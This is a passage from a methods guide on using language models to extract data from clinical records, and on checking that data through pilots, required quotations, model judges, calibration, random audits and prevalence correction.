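Much of this gain probably came from training rather than from the extra questions. The classifier was trained on labelled records, while the main question was used alone without such training. For some criteria, nearly all patients also had the same answer, and a classifier can learn that nearly every patient meets a criterion even if the record never mentions it. Muric and colleagues also chose the best of several classifiers by their scores on the test records, which inflates the result.

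A second experiment, with GPT-3.5, better shows what the extra questions add. A trained classifier scored 0.76 on average with one question, 0.80 with three more and 0.82 with up to ten in all. These gains of four and six points are smaller than the headline gain of 16 points for GPT-3.5.

These models are now old, but the method's main limit doesn't depend on the model. Related questions help when the evidence for something the researcher already wants to know is indirect. If a researcher asked whether the woman in the letter takes her medicine as prescribed, they might well learn why she stopped by adding a related question about cost. But someone first has to think of asking whether she takes it. Muric and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the initial questions, and in their small trials, questions written by experts generally worked better than those written by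 a model.

### Going back to the letters each time

If a model can read hundreds of letters in minutes, a researcher might not need a fixed table. May, Greß and colleagues tested this idea in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025), using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 240 synthetic letters about patients with advanced lung cancer. They first made a table of 14 variables, such as where the cancer had spread, its mutations, the treatment and the length of survival. Two other language models then wrote letters containing those values.

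Gemini extracted the 14 variables from 40 letters with over 99% accuracy in under four minutes, while a person took more than two hours and was 98% accurate. It also answered five counting questions directly from the letters, such as how many women had a mutation in the EGFR gene. Its counts were exactly right less often as the number of letters rose towards 240, especially when a question combined two or three facts.

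May and colleagues describe the errors as small, typically below 1%, but they define this percentage in two ways. In their methods section, they divide the error by the number of letters, and in their results section, they divide it by the correct count. The two percentages differ widely for rare combinations. If a model finds nine of 12 patients, the error is 25% of the correct count but only 1.25% of 240 letters.

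One run through all 240 letters cost an estimated 30 to 40 cents, so a researcher who thinks of a new question later can afford to run the letters again. Researchers therefore don't need to anticipate every question at the start, though they still have to think of each one eventually.

In the last experiment, May and colleagues addressed that problem by asking Gemini to read the letters and propose one new, clinically relevant hypothesis. They repeated this five times with 80 letters and five times with 160, and an oncologist judged each hypothesis. With 80 letters, the facts Gemini gave in support were fully correct all five times. With 160, they were fully correct once, partly correct twice and incorrect twice. Gemini was less reliable with more letters, even though more letters should make rare patterns easier to find.

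The most plausible hypotheses were mostly close to what oncologists already knew, and the two most novel were among the least biologically plausible. One of those two proposed that patients with a certain pair of mutations were more likely to develop severe bowel inflammation during immunotherapy.

"Fully correct" here means only that the letters contained the facts the model cited. Synthetic letters can't show whether the pattern exists in patients. The models that wrote the letters supplied everything in them except the 14 variables. The bowel inflammation was probably one of these added details, so any link between it and a mutation would reflect the writing model's tendencies or chance. Real letters contain unexpected facts because unexpected things happen to patients. Nobody had planted such facts in these letters for Gemini to find, so the experiment can't show what share it would have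 missed. A better test would plant a few unusual facts, such as patients stopping treatment because of cost, and count how often the model reported them without being asked about them.

May and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound. They also altered 40 letters, adding one typing error and one ambiguity or contradiction to each and removing one fact. The typing errors did no harm, but the other changes, especially the missing facts, made extraction much worse.

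### "Other, please specify" and "anything else?"

A less ambitious remedy is to add an "other, please specify" field, which lets the model give an answer that the value set lacks. If the only options for why a patient stopped her tablets were "side effects" and "no longer needed", the model could use the field to record that she stopped because of the cost. The field can't help if the questionnaire has no question about stopping tablets. People also seldom give answers outside a list they are shown, as the survey on jobs showed. Models may instead overuse the field, since GPT-5.4 nano chose vague categories such as "other" much more than the larger GPT-5.4 did in Murin's tests.

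An open question at the end can catch facts that no other question covers. Many surveys end by asking whether the respondent would like to add anything else. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, point out that researchers often ignore the replies or only glance through them. For medical records, a researcher could end by telling the model to list any reason the patient gave for refusing, changing or stopping treatment that the other answers do not cover, and to quote the sentence that gives it. This is narrower than "anything else?" because a model that could mention anything in a long record would produce far more than anyone could read.

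Researchers don't have to ask the closing question about every record. In 1966, Howard Schuman proposed following closed questions with open ones for a random sample of respondents, which keeps the cost down while the results still apply to everyone. If a fact appears in a share p of the records, the chance that a random sample of n records includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fact appears in 1% of records, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If it appears in one record in a thousand, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 records. Even when the sample includes the fact, somebody still has to notice it.

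Open answers can also reveal mistakes in the closed ones. Singer and Couper describe a survey that asked people whether they would agree to take part in research. When they read the reasons people gave, they found that the codes for willing and unwilling were reversed in the data file. Yes-or-no data from a medical questionnaire could contain the same error, and a few sentences of explanation for each of a sample of records would expose it.

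### What open questions cost

Open questions bring back the risk of made-up answers. Many records will contain nothing more to report, and a closing question that requires a reply can lead the model to invent something, just as a required field can. The prompt should therefore allow "nothing further" as an answer. Requiring a quotation that a program can check against the record also helps, although a genuine quotation may not support the model's conclusion.

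Shao and colleagues chose a fixed vocabulary partly because, they argue, free descriptions are harder to process and raise the risk of hallucination. They did not compare the two. The 799 notes with missed appointments in their results show that a fixed list does not always prevent hallucination.

Open answers are also harder to score. A reference standard for the diabetes question has one right answer for each letter, but for a closing question somebody has to decide whether each reported fact is true, whether another answer already covers it and whether it matters. Omissions are even harder to score because nobody knows how many facts worth reporting a record contains, so a model that reports three could have found all of them or only a tenth.

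Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, attributes the dominance of closed questions in surveys to the difficulty and expense of coding open answers, not to evidence that open questions measured opinion badly. Language models can now do much of this coding, which weakens the practical case for closed questions but creates a new problem, because one model may be judging what another has written.

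### The case for a fixed list

The strongest reason to keep a fixed list of questions is that it makes records comparable. Suppose a closing question brings up the cost of medicines in 30 of 1,000 letters. The researcher can't conclude that 3% of the letters mention cost, because the model may have left it out of other answers in favour of more important things. To get a count, the researcher has to ask whether each of the 1,000 letters mentions cost.

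A fixed list of questions, such as the 50 in *ClinStructor*, also lets other people see what went into a result. This is much harder when a model reads whole notes and picks out whatever seems relevant.

The third reason concerns false discoveries. Fourteen variables form 91 pairs. If no two variables were related and a researcher tested every pair at the usual 5% threshold, about four or five pairs would appear related by chance. When the list of questions and the analysis plan are written in advance, readers can count the tests and correct for them. When a model reads a pile of letters and returns one striking pattern, nobody knows how many others it passed over, so readers can't make that correction. The problem is worse when the model is cheap to run, because a researcher can keep adding questions until one produces a result.

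Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) quotes Schuman and Presser's conclusion that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions". They still thought it would be a serious mistake to abandon open questions, partly because new kinds of answer emerge over time. They also found signs that answers to closed questions could be more valid than answers to open ones, provided that the researcher had built the list of answers properly.

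Building a questionnaire properly means starting with open questions. Singer and Couper recommend putting a question in open form to a random sample before writing the list of answers. With medical records, a model could answer an open question about a few hundred letters, and the researcher could turn anything important into a fixed question with its own value set. The researcher should then test any suspected pattern on different letters, because the letters that suggested it will nearly always seem to confirm it. Repeating the open question every few months would show whether the questionnaire had gone out of date.

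Each new question has to be asked of the old records too, or its column will be empty for every earlier patient. Adding it to the existing prompt could also change the other answers, as the item about misplacing things suggests. Asking it in a separate prompt avoids this but takes longer. When May and colleagues asked for their 14 variables one at a time, 40 letters took 46 minutes instead of four, and accuracy was 99.8% instead of 99.5%.

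## How can the answers be checked and corrected before they are used?

A new question needs testing before a model answers it for thousands of records. Programs and other models can then check each answer against its record, and people can read a sample. Each method misses some errors that another would catch.

### Pilot the questions, including on silent records

The first step is to run the questionnaire on records that human abstractors have already read. For each question, some of these records should lack the answer, because a model that never answers "not documented" can still look perfect if every record contains the answer.

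In *Evaluation of Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Clinical Abstraction of Electronic Health Records*, Manghnani, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared a system of two language models with two abstractors, who separately read the records of 222 patients with advanced lung cancer, averaging 248 pages per patient. When both abstractors had found a value, the system also gave one 90% of the time. When neither had, the system still gave a value in 38.5% of cases for biomarkers (tumour features that help to guide treatment) and 4.9% of cases for everything else. The main cause was that the system often included tests by Tempus, the company that published the study, although the biomarker fields were only for results from outside laboratories. Many of the extra values were therefore real results entered in the wrong field, which clearer instructions might have prevented.

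A pilot should use separate records for improving the prompt and for measuring the final error rate. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes, warns that testing changes on the final evaluation records would fit the prompt to those records. The set used to improve the prompt also has to be large enough to contain the less common problems. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, a breast cancer study, reports developing its prompt in two days, starting with 10 cases and then using 20. If a type of error affects 5% of records, a set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no example of it.

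### Generate questions with known answers

Abstractors' time is expensive, so a model can write extra test questions. In January 2026, Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive had GPT-5 divide one hospital note into 50 passages and write a question from each (*Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction*). Each passage supplies the correct answer to its question, so nobody has to search the record for it. One question was why staff had not examined a patient before surgery, and the answer in the passage was that the patient was intubated and sedated.

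Two older models then answered the questions, using relevant parts of the note found by a search program. A person judged 78% of GPT-4o mini's answers correct and 76% of Flan-T5 Large's, a difference of one question. The models' automatic scores, based on shared words, were much further apart, at 0.50 and 0.35, so they were a poor substitute for reading the answers.

This method can quickly show that a model or a search program is failing, but its questions are easier than a real questionnaire's. They tend to reuse the note's own words, which helps the search program, and they all have answers. An analyst could add unanswerable questions by taking questions written from one patient's note and asking them about another's. Somebody would have to confirm that the second note doesn't answer them, since two patients may share a diagnosis. The generated questions also can't replace a pilot of the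 actual questionnaire, because they don't test its wording or value sets.

### Require a quotation

For the main run, the prompt can require a quotation with every substantive answer. As in Vera Zúñiga's system, a program can then change an answer to "unknown" if the quoted words aren't in the record. This takes almost no extra work and catches invented quotations.

When quotations are matched against the source, differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation should be ignored. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Only 45% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source exactly, but another 24% differed only in formatting. Ignoring such differences, at least 94% of the quotations from 11 of the models matched, compared with 66% to 79% for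 the other three, which were all small.

A genuine quotation can still fail to support the answer. Suppose a record contains these sentences:

| Sentence in the record | Quotation | Answer it fails to support |
|---|---|---|
| Her mother has diabetes. | "has diabetes" | She has diabetes |
| There is no evidence that she has diabetes. | "she has diabetes" | She has diabetes |
| She no longer smokes. | The whole sentence | She has never smoked |
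| Her blood pressure was 152/90. | The whole sentence | She has diabetes |

All four quotations would pass an exact-match check. Requiring whole sentences would let a reader see the first two errors, but a program that only compares text would still miss them.

Quotations that don't support the answer seem to be much more common than invented ones. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for six possible symptoms of bowel cancer and a family history of the disease in 578 notes about adults under 50 in Dallas. The model had to give evidence for each "yes". Automatic checks flagged 367 of the 4,033 answers, some for more than one reason. Only eight had evidence with no apparent source in the note, and 46 had evidence that matched the note weakly. In 222 cases, the checks found that the evidence did not properly support the answer. For one patient,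 the model answered "yes" to abdominal pain but ​accurately quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding.

A quotation may also support only part of an answer. In the guideline study, Claude Opus 5 provided genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%. In one case, Claude Opus 5 stated that a pregnant woman should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but its quotation mentioned only the aspirin and not the 12 weeks. The missing evidence was usually in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When another model searched those sections, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%.

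These claims were sentences that often combined several facts, so a "yes" or "no" about one fact should be easier to support. Dates, doses and reasons for stopping a drug are more like the guideline claims, so for those fields the prompt should allow several quotations and require them to cover every part of the answer. A similar instruction improved the results of most models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

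The answer "not documented" means that the letter doesn't mention diabetes, so there is no quotation to check. A program can instead search for words such as "diabetes", "diabetic", "HbA1c" and "insulin", and send the record for a second reading if it finds any.

### Have a second model judge the evidence

Checking whether a sentence supports an answer requires a person or another language model. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system for this at Stanford. They designed it to check summaries of hospital stays, but a program could turn a questionnaire answer into a statement, such as "The patient has diabetes", and check it in the same way.

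VeriFact splits the text into statements, either whole sentences or shorter claims of one fact each. It splits the patient's other notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, uses these to label the statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". "Not supported" includes statements that the record contradicts or supports only in part. Increasing the number of retrieved facts improved the results more than changing any other setting, and the results were still improving at 50.

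The test used two summaries of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a doctor and one by Llama. Three clinicians labelled every statement. The reference standard was the majority label, or the label reached by discussion when all three disagreed. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements and results from nine judge models. In the 2025 preprint, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of sentences from the model-written summaries. The figure is 93.2% in the version published in the journal *NEJM AI*, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), compared with at most 88.5% agreement between clinicians.

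This does not show that VeriFact judges records better than a clinician. The 88.5% measures how often clinicians agreed with each other, while VeriFact's score measures agreement with their consensus, which contains fewer individual mistakes. If two clinicians choosing between two labels are each right 94% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree only about 89% of the time. The 88.5% also applies to the short claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8% in the preprint.

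High agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are true. The notes supported most of the model-written sentences, and in the version that Chung and colleagues describe in most detail, VeriFact never labelled any of those sentences "not addressed", the label that a made-up answer should get when the record doesn't mention the subject. Clinicians also had trouble with this label. They agreed only about 31% of the time when at least one of them chose it for a statement from a model-written summary. Merging "not supported" and "not addressed" into one warning avoids the problem, with little loss for a researcher who only wants to remove unsupported answers.

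The doctors' summaries are a harder test and probably a more relevant one, because they often included facts that were missing from the available notes. Even with the two labels merged, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on only about 79% of the statements in these summaries. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it will support a wrong diagnosis that someone has copied from an old note. It can't find omissions, because it only checks the statements it is given.

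In the Dallas study, when automatic checks flagged an answer, the model reread the note and could change its answer, for up to five rounds. The counts below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | First answers | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| False "yes" answers | 153 | 88 |
| Missed findings | 207 | 209 |
| Precision | 76.4% | 84.9% |
| Recall | 70.5% | 70.2% |

Checking removed more than two-fifths of the false "yes" answers but did not reduce the number of missed findings, although one of the checks was specifically for them. Of the 133 answers it changed, 98 became right and 35 became wrong. For rectal pain, it corrected 43 answers and introduced eight errors, but for diarrhoea it corrected two and introduced seven. A researcher should therefore measure the effect on each question in the pilot and leave out the second check where it makes the answers worse. The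 labels came from one clinician, so some of these changes may be misclassified.

In both studies, the same model wrote the text and judged it. That can work, because judging one claim is a narrower task than reading a whole record, but a model may repeat its own misreading. GPT-5.5 also judged its own replies far more leniently than other companies' models did. A judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution, and using several takes little time. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a model that rated each summary of patients' records in 22 seconds, while doctors took about ten minutes. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of models could reliably replicate doctors' fact-checking.

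### Ask more than once

A researcher can also ask the same question several times, in different words to measure the flip rate, or in the same words with some randomness in the model's output. Disagreement among the answers suggests that the answer is uncertain and that a person should read the record.

Comparing free-text answers is harder, because they can differ in wording but not in meaning. Asked why the woman in the letter stopped her tablets, a model might answer "cost", "she could not afford them" and "they were too expensive". Semantic entropy measures disagreement between meanings. Kuhn and colleagues, whose work Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues cite in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (2025), put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

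semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum covers all the groups. If ten answers all mean that she stopped because of the cost, the entropy is 0. If seven mean cost and three mean side effects, it is 0.88, and an even split gives the maximum for two groups, which is 1. For questions with a value set, each permitted answer is already a group.

Entropy only detects errors that vary between repeated answers. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a researcher takes the majority of five answers. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the model misreads the same phrase every time, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time, and those wrong answers will have an entropy of 0. Real errors seem closer to the second case, since the best model in the Finnish study mostly repeated its mistakes when the researchers reworded the questions.

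Hooman and colleagues tested a related measure, based on the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" when it first answered. They flagged 571 uncertain negative answers, of which 53 (9.3%) were wrong. That is only about one and a half times the error rate for all the model's negative answers, which was about 6%. A further review of the flagged answers recovered five missed findings but added 35 false ones. Uncertainty was a reason to have a person check these answers, but not a good basis for changing them automatically.

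### Set a confidence threshold for each question

If a model provides a probability for each answer, a program can accept answers above a threshold and send the others to a person. The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time.

Calibration can look perfect overall and still be poor for individual questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. Half are about which breast a cancer is in, and 490 of those 500 are right. The other half are about drug treatment before surgery, and 410 of those are right. Overall, 90% of the answers are right, which matches the model's confidence, but accepting every answer with at least 90% confidence would let through 90 wrong answers about treatment. The pilot should therefore include enough labelled answers to set a separate threshold for each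 question.

The labels also have to come from the record, not from blood tests. Otherwise a model that guesses "no" when a letter doesn't give the answer can seem well calibrated, and its guesses will pass the threshold.

Conformal prediction, which Kolbeinsson and colleagues used with some models, is a different way to decide when to abstain. It uses labelled records to find a cut-off for the model's probabilities, then keeps every answer that passes. They set the cut-off so that the remaining answers should include the right one for 90% of records. If only "yes" remains, the program accepts it, but if "yes" and "not documented" both remain, it abstains. The 90% is an average across records, so, like overall calibration, it can hide poor results on a particular question. The method also depends on new records resembling the labelled ones.

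Some companies' models return no probabilities, so for those models Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to use agreement between differently worded prompts instead. They also found that a model could seem well calibrated with one prompt and still change its answers when they reworded the prompt, so a threshold set with one prompt should not be reused with another.

### Train the model to be less confident when it is wrong

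Researchers who can retrain an open model can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples of their own task. Abumelha and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Nemo to find the passages in each patient note that matched a list of expected features. Medical students wrote the notes during an American licensing examination, in which actors played patients with one of ten standard conditions.

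The first stage was ordinary fine-tuning on notes with the correct passages marked. In the second, the model extracted passages itself, and a program compared them with the experts' markings. A wrong passage led to a penalty if the model's confidence was above a threshold, which rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. The penalty grew with the square of the confidence. A separate penalty discouraged missed features.

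On 1,839 new notes, the final model produced 311 hallucinated features, 89.9% fewer than the 3,081 from the original model, which had seen only a few examples in its prompt. Missed features fell from 6,376 to 708. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 notes had already cut hallucinated features to 465, or by 84.9%. The further fall to 311 can't be credited to the penalties alone, because the final model also learned from 700 notes instead of 100. It is fairer to compare the two stages when both were trained on the same 100 notes, and there the second stage raised F1 from 0.952 to 0.973.

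"Hallucinated" is also an imprecise word for these errors. A program had already removed passages it couldn't find in the notes, so many of the remaining errors were real text matched to the wrong feature. For example, the model cited "tylenol did not help" as evidence that an asthma inhaler had not helped. Others were correct findings that the experts had not marked. The training and test notes described the same ten conditions, so the results don't show how well the method would work on hospital records.

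The training made calibration worse. Average confidence stayed near 84% while performance rose to 98.6%, and the average gap between the two grew from 6.0 to 14.7 percentage points. The model's confidence was now too low, which is safer than too high, but a threshold chosen before training would send many correct answers for review. Anyone who retrains a model therefore has to set its thresholds again.

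### Audit a random sample

Automatic checks do not show how many errors they have missed. In the Dallas study, the system sent 61 answers to people for review, but about 297 answers were wrong after checking. Even if all 61 were wrong, at least 236 wrong answers would have reached the data unreviewed. A person therefore has to check a random sample of the answers that passed.

Finding no fabricated answers in the sample does not mean that there are none. As with rare facts in a sample of records, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of answers that are fabricated. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit:

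p ≈ 3 / n.

If a reviewer checks 100 answers and finds no fabrications, the fabrication rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 fabricated answers in a dataset of 10,000. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 checked answers with no fabrications.

The limit applies only to the group from which the sample came. If the 100 answers are spread evenly over 20 questions, each question has only five, and finding no fabrications in five answers is consistent with a fabrication rate of up to 45% for that question. The sample should also match the kind of error being measured, since fabrications are among the substantive answers, particularly when the record doesn't mention the subject, and omissions are among the "not documented" answers. An analyst who wants to measure both should sample the two groups separately and weight the results by the size of each group.

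The calculation assumes that auditors notice every fabrication. If they catch only 80%, the limit after finding none in 100 answers rises from 3% to 3.75%. Auditors who see only the quotation would save time but miss a contradiction elsewhere in the record. For at least part of the sample, they should read the full record and answer the question before seeing the model's answer.

### Correct the totals

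An audit also provides what is needed to correct a count. The model's "yes" answers include true cases that it found and patients without the condition whom it wrongly counted:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence).

Rearranging this gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

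In the earlier example of a rare disease, the model answered "yes" for 484 of 10,000 patients, an apparent prevalence of 4.84%. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%,

true prevalence = (0.0484 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0184 / 0.92 = 2%.

The corrected total is 200 patients, but the formula does not identify which of the 484 are wrong or which patients the model missed. The correction can be used to report how common a disease is, but not to choose whom to treat or invite to a trial.

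For a rare condition, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the same 484 answers would imply a prevalence of 0.9%, and at 98% they would imply 3.1%. A small audit can't distinguish between these specificities. Even if people checked 1,000 patients without the disease and found 30 false "yes" answers, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would allow a true prevalence from about 0.6% to 3%.

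The meaning of the corrected total also depends on the reference standard. If auditors compared the answers with the letters, the formula estimates how many letters document the disease. An estimate of how many patients have the disease must also account for the letters that don't mention it, as in the smoking example.

Correcting a comparison between groups is riskier, because the model may make more mistakes in one group than in another, for example if one hospital's notes are full of copied text. Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is 95% at both hospitals, but specificity is 99% at hospital A and 95% at hospital B, an average of 97%.

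| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 2% | 2% |
| Apparent prevalence | 2.88% | 6.80% |
| Corrected with the average specificity | −0.1% | 4.1% |
| Corrected with the hospital's own specificity | 2% | 2% |

Using the average specificity gives the right total for the two hospitals together, but it makes the disease seem common at one and gives an impossible negative rate at the other. The same error could make a treatment look harmful if the patients who received it had longer or messier records. Researchers who plan to compare groups therefore need an audit large enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity in each one.
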